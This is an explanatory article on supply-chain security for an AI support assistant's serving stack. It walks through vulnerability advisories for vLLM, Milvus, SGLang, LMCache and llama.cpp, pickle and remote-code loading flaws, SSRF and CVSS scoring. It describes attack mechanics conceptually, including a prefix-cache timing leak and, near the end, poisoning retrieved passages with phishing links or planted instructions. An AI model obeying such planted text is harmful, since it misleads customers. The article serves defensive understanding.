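# Supply-chain security for AI systems: software vulnerabilities, provenance attestations and retired base models

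## The software around a model and how its flaws are recorded

Supply-chain security protects a product against faults and tampering in components that its makers got from others. An AI product has many such components, because its makers rarely write the program that serves the model, the database that supplies it with documents or the service that routes requests to it, and they often start from a model that another organisation trained. Ordinary software has long had a public register that gives each flaw a number, a severity score and a notice naming the affected versions. More recently, it has gained signed records of where a file came from and which build produced it. AI products depend on both, but models add their own difficulties. A model file can hold many gigabytes of numbers that nobody can check by reading, and the publisher of a base model (a model that others fine-tune) can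 withdraw it.

### One question through a support assistant

A hypothetical software company runs a customer assistant that accepts text and images but not video. Its engineers took an open-weight base model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, and fine-tuned it on old support tickets. This produced an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes the base model's behaviour when the two run together. vLLM, an open-source inference library, loads the base model and adapter and uses them to answer requests. Manuals and past tickets are stored in Milvus, a vector database. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Milvus stores that list beside the passage and finds the lists nearest to a given one. Requests to the language model go through LiteLLM, a gateway that routes them to the company's own server or to commercial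 providers and holds the access keys for all of them.

A customer asks why exports have failed since the last update and attaches a screenshot. The company's web application sends the text to the embedding model, which returns a list of numbers. The application passes this list to Milvus, which returns the few nearest passages. The application then puts the passages, the question and the screenshot into one prompt and sends it to LiteLLM. LiteLLM forwards the prompt to vLLM, the model writes an answer, and the answer returns by the same route.

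Every component on this route handles data or credentials worth stealing. The process that runs the embedding model reads each question, and it read every manual and ticket when the company filled the database. Milvus stores those texts. OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, reports that before versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10, a Milvus metrics port accepted commands without authentication, including commands to alter data and manage credentials. LiteLLM reads all the prompts and answers that pass through it, and a thief who copies its keys can use them elsewhere until the company revokes them.

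vLLM can reach further than its job suggests. If a request contains the address of an image, the server fetches it. A hostile customer whose image addresses the application passes on could therefore point the server at machines inside the company's network, or at the cloud provider's metadata service, which on many clouds hands out temporary credentials. vLLM's *Security* page advises operators to list the domains from which the server may fetch. When vLLM spreads a model over several machines with Ray, a framework for distributed computing, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the others, and those variables often include download tokens and cloud keys. An operator can also switch on the loading of adapters at runtime, which is off by default. Anyone who then reaches that route can change how the assistant behaves.

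Customers of the assistant also share a cache. vLLM stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way, so the first word of the answer arrives sooner. An attacker can time that first word to test whether a guessed opening matches somebody else's prompt. The vLLM developers cite research in which openings of just eight tokens (word fragments) gave a nearly perfect signal of a match. They let operators add a secret value for each customer to keep the caches separate.

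An access key protects only part of the server, because vLLM checks it only on paths that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference. The server does not require a key for /invocations, which runs the model, or /update_weights, which can replace the model's parameters. In the support assistant, LiteLLM sits between customers and vLLM, so customers cannot call these paths unless someone has misconfigured the network. An intruder who already has access to another machine on the internal network may well be able to call them.

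### Flawed software and tampered software

A chain like this can fail because genuine software contains a mistake, or because someone altered the software before it reached the company. GitHub, which hosts the code of vLLM and Milvus and runs a large advisory database, distinguishes vulnerabilities from malware by intent and remedy. Developers usually introduce a vulnerability by accident, and the advisory about it names the earliest version without the problem. Malware is deliberately harmful and has no safe version, so the user has to remove it.

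An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw, the affected versions and the fix. It works well for accidental flaws. Everybody who installed vLLM 0.14.0 has the same code and the same mistakes, so one notice covers them all, and upgrading fixes the problem. Advisories work poorly for tampering. Suppose an attacker steals a gateway maintainer's upload password and publishes a new release containing a credential stealer. The version number looks normal and the public source code is clean. The stealer has already run by the time somebody notices it and an advisory is published.

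A provenance attestation would help the company check, before installation, whether the file came from the project's own build. It is a signed statement of which build system made a file, from which source and with which inputs. A specification called SLSA grades how trustworthy such statements are. The attacker's upload would lack a valid attestation. But attestations don't protect against honest mistakes, because a flawed release built by the right workflow from the right source can carry an accurate one.

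In practice, the databases do not cleanly separate vulnerabilities from malicious code. The CVE Program, which issues the public identifiers for flaws, forbids its members to count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, but its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow them to count a genuine product that someone has turned malicious. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) says that since 28 July 2026 the company's database has also included reports of malicious packages from a list maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation. These reports now cover PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that nobody reads each report before it is published, because a review queue lasting days would help attackers. Users must switch on the malware alerts to receive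 them, and an alert can arrive only after someone has found the malware.

### Digests, signatures and files that run code

Checks against tampering use digests and signatures. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, it has 64 hexadecimal characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single byte of the file gives a different digest. If the company records the base model's digest when it tests the model, it can later confirm that it is loading the same bytes. However, a digest does not identify the author, and an attacker who replaces a file on a website can usually replace the digest printed beside it. A signature links the file to its publisher, who computes it from the digest with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes, but not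 that the bytes are harmless or that only the publisher had the key.

Whether merely opening a malicious file can do damage depends on the file's format. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save model parameters, stores a sequence of instructions for rebuilding objects, which can include importing a named function and calling it. Legitimate programs use this to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands. Unless the loader restricts which functions it will call, the command runs during loading, before the program has anything to inspect. Safetensors, a format that the model hub Hugging Face developed in response, has no instruction for calling functions. A safetensors file contains the length of its header, then a header listing the name, number type, shape and position of each block of parameters, then the raw numbers, which the loader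 copies into memory.

Safetensors removes only this danger. The program that reads the file can still have bugs, the parameters can still make a model behave badly, and a model's download page may offer safe parameters alongside remote model code (Python files that run when the model loads). Deserialization flaws, which let data run code when a program turns it back into objects, also occur outside model files. vLLM loads its own cached files without checking their integrity, and some are in formats that can run code, so anyone who can write to the cache directory may be able to take over the server. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* (2026) lists another flaw, CVE-2025-29783, through which data arriving over the network could run code, but only where the operator had configured a component called Mooncake.

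### The life of an advisory

One example in the register is CVE-2026-22778, a flaw in vLLM. A malformed image made the server return an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's memory at unpredictable locations to make attacks harder, and the leaked address cut the possible locations from four billion to about eight. A second flaw, in a video-decoding component that vLLM uses, let an attacker overwrite memory. Together, the two flaws let a stranger run commands on the server.

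The vLLM project's *Vulnerability Management* page directs people to report vulnerabilities through a confidential channel on GitHub, where a small team decides whether the report is right and works on a fix with the maintainers. For this stage, GitHub's *Repository security advisories* page describes a draft advisory that outsiders cannot see and a temporary private copy of the code for preparing the fix.

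The team then asks for a CVE identifier. GitHub is one of several hundred organisations, called numbering authorities, that can issue one. It usually reviews a request within 72 hours, and reserving an identifier makes nothing public. To qualify, the problem must be a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE Program allows the authorities to exclude insecure default settings that are well documented and widely known. vLLM's keyless paths are documented, so an operator who reads only advisories may never learn about them.

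GitHub reserved this flaw's number on 9 January 2026. According to the chronology in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), the developers made the first repair in vLLM's code the same day. The advisory followed on 2 February and pointed users to version 0.14.1. For those 24 days, anyone reading the public code closely could have seen the repair, while users had no notice to act on. vLLM's team aims to keep that interval short, but an open-source project that develops in public can hardly eliminate it.

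Once the advisory is out, the numbering authority should publish the identifier's record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. GitHub published this record, *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (CVE Program, 2026), on 2 February, and the US National Vulnerability Database received it the same day. The standards institute NIST (2026), which runs the database, used to try to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every entry. It stopped on 15 April 2026, after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It still lists every CVE, but it adds details only to those that meet its priority criteria, and it no longer routinely scores flaws that the numbering authority has already scored.

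Other databases copy the notice and rework it. OSV imports from the CVE list and from a database of Python packages, among others. GitHub's curators match each advisory to a package name, check the version range against the release history and look for duplicates. GitHub's page on repository advisories allows up to 72 hours for this review. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that reviews began to take longer in mid-April 2026, first about a week and then, for a meaningful share, several weeks. This happened even though the curators published a record 1,560 reviewed advisories in May. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) counts 10,492 reviewed advisories from 2026 by 23 September, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the three preceding years.

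The delay matters because Dependabot, GitHub's alert service, sends alerts only for reviewed advisories. It compares them with a project's list of dependencies and notifies the owners of a match. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) reports that GitHub had reviewed 8.2% of 288,604 advisories from 2019 to 2025. That low share overstates the problem, since GitHub reviews only flaws in packages from the registries it supports, and the feed from the national database covers all kinds of other software. The more serious gap for the support assistant is that the supported registries include PyPI, and so vLLM and LiteLLM, but no model hub. GitHub's reviews therefore don't cover the base model, the adapter or the parameters of the embedding model.

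An advisory also keeps changing after publication. On 3 February CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a note to the vLLM record that it had seen no exploitation and that attackers could automate the attack. NIST's change history shows that Red Hat, which ships vLLM inside its own products, was still adding fixed releases on 29 June. The databases also classify the flaw differently, which affects any count of flaws by type. GitHub filed it as sensitive information in a log file and Red Hat as a revealing error message, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds the memory overwrite.

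According to a further notice in July, the repair had been incomplete. Developers had cleaned the error messages on one set of paths, then added new paths that returned error messages uncleaned. The text of OSV's entry traces the oldest of these new paths to code from 15 January 2026, but the entry's machine-readable range marks every release from 0.0.1 to 0.23.0 as affected. A scanner that uses the range will flag early versions that never contained the code.

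### What goes into a CVSS score

The original vLLM flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10, and the leak that came back in July has 5.3. A fixed formula calculates each score from the scorer's answers to eight questions, chosen from a set list. The original flaw was rated as exploitable over the network by an attack that is not complex and requires no privileges or user action. The damage was rated as staying within the component's own sphere of authority, with a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

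Version 3.1 of the standard assigns a number to each answer. The first four give an exploitability value of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. A high loss counts as 0.56, and the three losses combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915, which the formula multiplies by 6.42 to get an impact of 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. The leak alone has the same exploitability, but its only loss is a low loss of confidentiality, which counts as 0.22. Its impact is therefore 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41, and its total is 5.3. On the scale NIST publishes, 9.8 is "Critical" and 5.3 is "Medium".

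So the two scores differ only in whether the scorer assumes that the attacker can also use the second flaw. None of the eight questions covers how a particular company runs the software. According to GitLab's entry, deployments that don't serve a video model are unaffected. The support assistant doesn't serve one, but a scanner that finds vLLM 0.14.0 on its server will still report a critical flaw with a score of 9.8. The flaw that applies to the assistant is the leak scored at 5.3, because the assistant accepts images.

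## Advisories for inference libraries

Whether a flaw matters for the support assistant depends largely on which model the server runs, which optional features are on and who can reach its ports. The flaw's severity score doesn't account for these conditions, but advisories for inference libraries usually list them. Grouping the advisories by cause also suggests that developers often fix one instance of a mistake, only for the same mistake to turn up elsewhere in the same program or in a competitor's.

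### Sockets that accepted pickled objects

A large model may need more processors than one machine has, so an inference library often runs as several processes that send each other work. Many of the Python libraries do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library that carries data between sockets, the points at which programs connect to a network. Its Python version, pyzmq, includes a function that receives a message and rebuilds it with pickle. Pickle can call functions while it rebuilds an object, so anyone who can send a message to a socket read this way can run code on the receiving machine. ZeroMQ does not check who is sending unless the developers set that up.

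In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, found this function in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. The socket was open to the network and required no credentials. Meta fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, that October by replacing pickle with JSON, a text format that can hold numbers, words and lists but no instructions.

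Oligo's researchers then searched other projects and found nearly the same code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server, SGLang and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve. They named the pattern ShadowMQ and attributed it to copying between projects. There is direct evidence of this for some of the projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives no similar evidence that vLLM's code came from Meta's, and the two teams could easily have chosen the same convenient function independently.

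The repairs also differ in strength. In June 2025 Modular fixed CVE-2025-60455 by replacing pickle with msgpack, a compact data format. NVIDIA added a check called HMAC to TensorRT-LLM, in which the sender computes a code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message without a valid code. HMAC does not restrict what a message may contain, so an attacker who obtains the key can still send a malicious one. The NVIDIA flaw, CVE-2025-23254, affects all versions before 0.18.2. In NVIDIA's description, recorded in GCVE (2025), the attacker uses local access to the server, a narrower condition than the open network socket that Oligo describes. TensorRT-LLM has since had further deserialization flaws, and Corgea, a security company, lists a change in which NVIDIA's developers replaced another pickle call in code that handles model weights.

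Sources disagree on whether vLLM's version of the flaw, CVE-2025-30165, has been fixed. Oligo counts it as fixed because vLLM now uses a newer engine, V1, that does not have the flaw. The Hacker News, a security news site, calls it unfixed but addressed by making V1 the default. vLLM's developers wrote that they had "decided not to fix this issue" because the old V0 engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and a repair would have been invasive. Corgea's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* reproduces their text. However, GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) lists 0.10.0 as the fixed version and all earlier versions from 0.5.2 onward as affected.

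The vLLM vulnerability affects only operators who run the V0 engine and spread one model over several machines. The vulnerable code runs on the secondary machines, which connect to the main one, so an attacker must first control the main machine or redirect the traffic between them. V0 has no patch, so operators who still use this setup can only follow the developers' advice to keep the machines on a secure network.

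GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* includes four other flaws of this kind, in which vLLM turned data from the network into objects without adequate checks. They were in a remote-control server in version 0.6.0, a message queue in 0.6.2, the Mooncake integration and a service that moves cached results between machines. The Mooncake sockets listened on all network interfaces, which made it more likely that an attacker could reach them.

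The problem lasted longest in SGLang. In 2025 Oligo described SGLang's fixes as incomplete. In March 2026 Orca Security, another security company, reported three more pickle flaws in SGLang after auditing software for serving language models. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, described the conditions for exploiting them. CVE-2026-3059 requires the operator to have enabled multimodal generation, and CVE-2026-3060 requires a feature that runs a model's encoder separately from the rest. In both cases the attacker must know the port and be able to reach it. CVE-2026-3989 is in a script that replays saved requests, so the attacker must get somebody to run it on a malicious file. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists SGLang 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected by that flaw.

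CERT/CC published another group of flaws in May, including CVE-2026-7301 in the scheduler for multimodal generation. It distinguishes this flaw from the March ones, in which SGLang had opened the socket on all network interfaces without the user's knowledge. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on 16 July, describes CVE-2026-14890, which affects a backup feature for models that operators split into specialised parts across processors. In both May and July, CERT/CC published with no patch available and had received no reply from SGLang's maintainers.

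The pattern also appears in software used alongside inference libraries. LMCache stores intermediate results from vLLM and similar servers so that the servers can reuse them. It can run as a separate server that other processes reach through ZeroMQ, and that server unpacked one type of message with pickle before checking the message's type. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that it affects versions 0.3.9 through 0.5.5 and that no fixed version existed at the time. Version 0.3.9 was released in October 2025, a year after Meta's repair. In September 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) listed a critical deserialization flaw in LightLLM, another inference library.

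By default, LMCache's server accepts connections only from its own machine. But the project's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running software on a cluster of machines, makes the server listen on every network interface, so operators who copy it lose that protection. The official container images also run LMCache as root, the account with full control over the container.

With a single vLLM server, most of these sockets either do not exist or can be reached only from within the machine. They become a concern when engineers have to spread the assistant's work over several servers. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers. Oligo identified them by the first bytes of a ZeroMQ connection, which do not show whether the program behind the socket uses pickle.

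### A leaked address and a borrowed video decoder

CVE-2026-22778, the vLLM flaw scored 9.8, came partly from code that vLLM's developers did not write. vLLM decodes videos with OpenCV, an image-processing library whose package includes its own copy of FFmpeg, a widely used set of video tools. The memory overwrite happened in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also store video frames.

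OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* attributes the vulnerability to a missing size check in the JPEG 2000 decoder. A JPEG 2000 image stores brightness and colour in separate channels, and the decoder allocates a memory buffer for each. The brightness buffer is usually larger. A file can also contain an instruction that reassigns the channels, which the decoder applied without checking buffer sizes. If the file sent brightness data to a colour buffer, the data ran past the end and overwrote adjacent memory.

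That overwrite alone would not normally have given an attacker control of the server. To take over a program, an attacker has to redirect it to a particular place in memory. Without the leaked address, nearly every guess at that place would fail, probably by crashing the server. The error message revealed roughly where things were in memory, but it gave the attacker no way to change anything there.

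Versions from 0.8.3 up to 0.14.1 had both weaknesses. An access key did not protect a server with a video model, because an attacker could use the /invocations path, which required no key. Red Hat offered its customers no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability, while OX Security suggested disabling video models until the server was upgraded.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), Google published the decoder flaw under its own CVE number on 9 September 2025, almost five months before the vLLM advisory. The flaw affects FFmpeg versions before 8.0. A vLLM operator could hardly have known that it mattered, because FFmpeg is bundled inside OpenCV's package and does not appear among the server's Python packages. Updating the operating system's copy of FFmpeg would not have changed OpenCV's copy, and some systems offered no update. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025)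 lists a fix for Ubuntu 24.04 but marks 22.04, 20.04 and 18.04 as ignored because adapting the fix to their older versions of FFmpeg was "too intrusive".

vLLM's developers dealt with both halves. They removed memory addresses from error messages and moved to an OpenCV release with a repaired decoder. This is why the leak that came back later was much less serious: on an up-to-date server, the known overflow was no longer there to combine with it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) dates the notice of the returning leak to 17 June, and OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) gives 0.23.1rc0, a release candidate, as the first repaired version. A leak of this kind would regain its value if somebody found another overflow.

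The leak returned in a way that is typical of vLLM's advisories. The server had a general error handler that cleaned every message reaching it, but Kai Aizen, the researcher who reported the leak, found five places that never used it, according to OSV. Some were newly added routes that caught their own errors and wrote their own replies. Others used WebSockets, connections that stay open for two-way exchange and bypass the handler. Aizen proposed one filter for all outgoing error messages, so that developers would not have to remember the cleaning step for each new route. According to a separate advisory in GitLab's list, the cleaning function removed memory addresses but left file paths and line numbers, which can reveal the name of the account running the server.

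### Remote model code that ran after the operator refused it

Some models on Hugging Face need remote model code because the standard libraries do not support their architectures. The auto_map entry in a model's configuration file names the class to load and where to find it, and Hugging Face's Transformers library can then download and run the code. Operators who set trust_remote_code to false in vLLM expect it to load the model's parameters without running this code. Five CVEs published between December 2025 and June 2026 describe ways the code could run anyway.

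The series begins with *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*, which the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published on 1 December 2025. A configuration class for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models looked up the auto_map entry itself and ran the code it found without checking the setting. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) explains that the entry could point to a different repository, in which case an engineer who read every file in the model's own repository before loading it would have found no malicious code.

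Version 0.11.1 fixed that class but left a more general route open. To find the implementation that fits a model, vLLM went through the model's auto_map entries at startup and passed them to Transformers, which ran the code. The project's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization*, traces this to the model registry, the part of vLLM that matches models to implementations. The registry did not check the setting either. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026) notes that the code ran before the server handled any request, so an attacker needed no access to the server, only influence over the model files the operator loaded.

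After the check was added to the registry, the files for individual models could still load further components on their own. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), which covers CVE-2026-27893, identifies two such files, for NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5 models. One loads a component that processes images and the other an image processor, and in both the developers had written the value "true" directly into the call. vLLM's own code therefore gave Transformers permission, whatever the operator had chosen. Neither earlier fix changed these lines.

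CVE-2026-4944 appears to be the same flaw under another number. GCVE's *GHSA-g57c-wgqx-8wx7* (2026), published in May, names the same two files in version 0.14.1 and describes the problem as an incomplete fix of the two earlier flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* advises customers to load only trusted models and restrict the server's access to untrusted repositories on Hugging Face.

CVE-2026-41523 affects vLLM, whose developers had written a check as an assert statement. Programmers use assert statements to catch their own mistakes during development, and Python discards them all when it runs in optimised mode. Without the check, a malicious model could run code while vLLM loaded an activation function, one of the small mathematical steps inside a neural network. NVD lists version 0.22.0 as the fix.

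| Identifier | Where the code could run | Affected vLLM versions | Particular condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | Nemotron configuration class | before 0.11.1 | configuration that uses this class |
| CVE-2026-22807 | model registry, at start-up | 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0 | any model with a malicious auto_map entry |
| CVE-2026-27893 | two model files | 0.10.1 to before 0.18.0 | NemotronVL or Kimi K2.5 model type |
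| CVE-2026-4944 | the same two model files | reported in 0.14.1 | NemotronVL or Kimi K2.5 model type |
| CVE-2026-41523 | loading of activation functions | before 0.22.0 | Python in optimised mode |

Each repair left another path open because vLLM has to check the setting, or pass it on correctly, at every point where it might load something from a model's repository. Support for a new model can add another such point. Repairing one call does not show that the others are correct, and a test that loads an ordinary model will not reach them.

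In every case, the operator has to load a model that the attacker has prepared or altered. The support assistant's base model comes from a known publisher, so the main dangers are a takeover of the publisher's account and engineers trying out unfamiliar models on a machine that holds credentials. For a company that ran neither of the two named model types and did not use optimised mode, version 0.14.0 already closed the known attack paths. Loading unfamiliar models on an isolated machine without valuable keys protects against both known and undiscovered ones.

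Pinning should also help here, since it fixes a model to a revision that somebody has reviewed. But an advisory in GitLab's list reports that vLLM could load code, image processors and some parameter files from the default revision even when the operator had specified another. Parts of the model could therefore change after the review without the operator knowing.

vLLM's access key and its protection for shared caches have failed in similar ways. NixOS, a Linux project that tracks flaws in its packages, records a bypass of the access key in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, which arose from the way a web framework trusted the server software beneath it. The secret value that keeps customers' caches separate got lost when certain models called a tool in the middle of an answer. vLLM sent the continuation of the request to its engine without the value, and stored the result in the cache that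 everyone shares. An attacker could again test whether somebody else's prompt began in a certain way.

### Requests to internal addresses

CVE-2026-33626 is a server-side request forgery flaw in LMDeploy, an inference library from the InternLM project. The requester supplies an image address, and LMDeploy sends a request to it from inside the network. If a support assistant uses LMDeploy with this flaw, a customer can make its server contact internal machines or the cloud provider's metadata service.

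vLLM's advisories show how hard it is to control which addresses a server fetches from. In 2025 the project reported that MediaConnector, the component that fetches images and other media, did not adequately restrict the hosts it would contact. A later advisory describes a way around the restriction. vLLM used two libraries to read an address, and they interpreted backslashes differently, so an attacker could write an address that passed the check as a permitted host but sent the download request to a different one.

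NixOS records a similar disagreement in versions from 0.15.1 until 0.17.0. The repaired check extracted the host name with one library, but one of the download functions used another library with different rules, so the program could check one host and download from another.

Two further advisories concern code that did not use MediaConnector's protections. vLLM's batch runner, which processes a file of requests, fetched any web address in the file. The processor for the MiMo V2 Omni model family downloaded images and audio itself and could also open files on the server's disk. The advisory on that processor refers to three earlier notices about the same kind of flaw.

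The list of permitted domains that vLLM's developers recommend therefore protects the assistant only where the code checks the list. A network rule that stops the vLLM machine from contacting the metadata service and other internal hosts would cover every code path, including ones that developers add later. The application could also download the images itself and pass on only their contents, but the company would then have to apply the same restrictions to the application.

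### Model files, tensors and oversized requests

Older PyTorch model files use pickle, a format that can run code when a file is loaded. vLLM's developers fixed one resulting flaw, CVE-2025-24357, by turning on a PyTorch option meant to make the loader accept only parameters. In PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, however, a malicious file could still run code with that option on. An operator who upgraded vLLM but kept an older PyTorch therefore remained vulnerable.

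The inference library llama.cpp uses GGUF, a model file format that avoids pickle. Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, also uses GGUF, and vLLM can load it. A GGUF file cannot make Python call a function, but it contains sizes that the program reading it uses to manage memory. vLLM's code for expanding compressed GGUF parameters stored some of these sizes in a number type too small for them, so it filled only part of the memory it had set aside for the result. The rest still held old data from the graphics processor's memory, which on a shared server could include data from other users' requests.

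CVE-2025-62164 affects vLLM 0.10.2 and later. Requests to vLLM's completions route can include prompt embeddings, which are lists of numbers that take the place of text, packed as PyTorch tensors. A tensor is a block of numbers, and a sparse tensor saves space by storing only the nonzero entries and their positions. vLLM's loading code depends on PyTorch, which stopped checking by default in version 2.8.0 whether those positions lie inside the block. As a result, a malformed tensor could corrupt vLLM's memory, which could crash the server and might let an attacker run code.

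The developers responded by switching the check on while a tensor loads. According to a 2026 advisory, this fix was incomplete because the switch applies to the whole process. When two tensors from one request load at the same time, the first to finish can turn the check off before the other has loaded.

llama.cpp is written in C and C++, languages in which a missing size check can let a program write outside its own data. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2026-137567. It is not in the code that reads model files but in an optional server that spreads a model's work over several machines, the same task for which the Python libraries had used ZeroMQ. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped its bounds check when the destination of a copy was a tensor with no elements. Anyone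 who could reach the server could crash it or run code on it without logging in. Builds b11450 to b12657 have the flaw. The developers released the repaired build, b12658, on 24 November, two days before the disclosure.

Many of vLLM's 2026 advisories describe requests that use up the server's memory or crash it. In one test on a server with a Qwen video model, adding 74 bytes to a request raised peak memory use from 2,271 to 13,629 mebibytes. The extra bytes set an option to sample a very large number of frames, and the existing frame limit did not apply to that option. LMDeploy has a comparable problem in a component that coordinates several servers. OffSeq reported on 26 November 2026 that, in versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0, an attacker can exhaust the component's memory without logging in.

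For the support assistant, a crash leaves customers without answers until the server restarts, but it does not by itself expose tickets or keys. An operator can reduce the risk by limiting request size and memory outside the inference library. Limits inside the library have had the same gaps as the other checks. For example, vLLM limited the length of decoded audio on its transcription route but not on its chat route, where a compressed file of a few kilobytes could expand to several gigabytes.

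### Harm and undiscovered flaws

An advisory for open-source software usually links to the affected or repaired code, so other programmers can confirm that the flaw existed. It seldom contains evidence about victims. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66448* includes CISA's assessment that nobody had exploited the Nemotron flaw, but CISA made it on 2 December 2025, one day after publication. Orca Security wrote that nobody had yet publicly confirmed an attack using CVE-2026-22778. A company may never find an intruder, and if it does, it has no duty to tell whoever wrote the advisory. The Hacker News points out that JFrog's advisory on the LMCache flaw gives operators no way to determine whether someone has already attacked their server.

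A library with few advisories may still have many flaws. The security firm X41 found the bypass of vLLM's access key while auditing source code, and the flaw had been present since version 0.3.0. Orca found flaws in SGLang because it had decided to examine that type of software. Some reports also remain unconfirmed for a time. On 6 October 2026, one GitHub user filed six more reports about LMCache, and the maintainers had confirmed none of them when The Hacker News wrote about them.

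vLLM's long list partly reflects a project that receives reports and publishes them, so it is poor evidence that vLLM is less secure than its competitors. The flaw in Sarathi-Serve is an example of the opposite. Oligo described it publicly and found that Microsoft had not repaired it, but the flaw had no CVE. A scanner that relies on CVEs would report nothing.

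## Advisories for vector databases and embedding models

The support assistant uses vLLM to generate answers from passages that Milvus retrieves. An intruder who can change those passages can change the answers without tampering with vLLM or the language model. Two critical Milvus advisories, published three months apart, describe how someone without a password could have done this.

### Two ways into Milvus without a password

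Client requests enter Milvus through a proxy that checks the sender's credentials. The sender also fills in labelled fields called headers, and one of these, sourceID, could be used instead of a password. Wiz's *CVE-2025-64513* traces the flaw to the login check, which wrongly relied on this header even though a sender can write anything in it.

According to OSV's *GHSA-mhjq-8c7m-3f7p* (2025), an intruder who used the flaw gained full administrative access, including the ability to read, change and delete data and manage whole collections, Milvus's equivalent of tables. ByteDance's Volcengine Milvus team found the flaw, and the developers fixed it in versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5. Operators who could not upgrade at once could have a load balancer delete the header from incoming requests. However, an intruder on another internal machine who can contact the proxy directly can still send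 the header, because those requests bypass the load balancer.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-26190, is on port 9091, which Milvus opens for monitoring and management. Milvus also exposed its complete REST interface there, the web addresses programs use to manage collections, query data and administer users. It required no credentials on this port, even when the operator had turned on authentication for the main ports. An intruder could insert or query data, create a user or change an existing user's password, according to OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026).

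The same port had a debug endpoint, an address that developers use to inspect a running program. It required a token, but the default token was the default value of another configuration setting, so it was the same in every installation where the operator had not changed it. Anyone who knew the token could read the password hashes of Milvus users and the keys to MinIO, the service that stores Milvus's files, or shut down the proxy. An intruder could also change the logging settings to write files to the server and potentially run code. Stolen MinIO keys still work after Milvus is upgraded, so an operator who suspects a break-in has to replace them too.

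OSV's entry also says that a significant number of Milvus servers are exposed on the internet, but gives no count. It suggests searching for servers that return a certain error message on port 9091, but programs other than Milvus can return the same message.

The fixes came in versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10, so a company that had moved to 2.6.5 because of the header flaw had to upgrade again in February. A company on 2.4.24 had to move to the 2.5 or 2.6 series, because OSV lists every release before 2.5.27 as affected and lists no fixed version in the 2.4 series.

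Another advisory about port 9091 followed in August. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69111* (2026) describes a Milvus shutdown endpoint that bypassed the REST interface's login check. An attacker could use it to stop the proxy or the components that store and search data. A firewall rule that lets only the monitoring system reach port 9091 would protect against this flaw and the February ones.

Milvus has also had flaws in how it checks what logged-in users may do. Aikido (2026), a security company's database, describes a search for a user's roles that matched any name with the same beginning, so a query about "admin" could return the roles of "admin2". The developers fixed this in version 2.6.8. Aikido listed the flaw in January, before it had a CVE. In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-10814* (2026) reported that Milvus identified permission grants by shortened fingerprints, which two different grants could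 share. Exploiting this flaw is difficult and requires local access.

### From an altered passage to a wrong answer

Milvus ranks passages by their vectors and does not check whether the text is true. Suppose a customer asks an assistant why exports have failed. An intruder with write access can replace the text of the relevant passage with a link to a fake login page and leave its vector unchanged. Milvus will still retrieve the passage, and the assistant may pass on the link. If the intruder deletes the passage instead, the model has to answer from less relevant text or from its training. Planted text can also contain instructions that the model may follow.

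Upgrading the database does not remove planted text. *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* (Eric, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese developer site iThome, mentions an experiment in which a model kept reading text from a contaminated document after the document had been withdrawn, because nobody had yet rebuilt the store of passages. After a break-in, the support company would have to rebuild its collection from the original manuals and tickets, or compare every stored passage with its source.

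### Chroma's server and the models it loads

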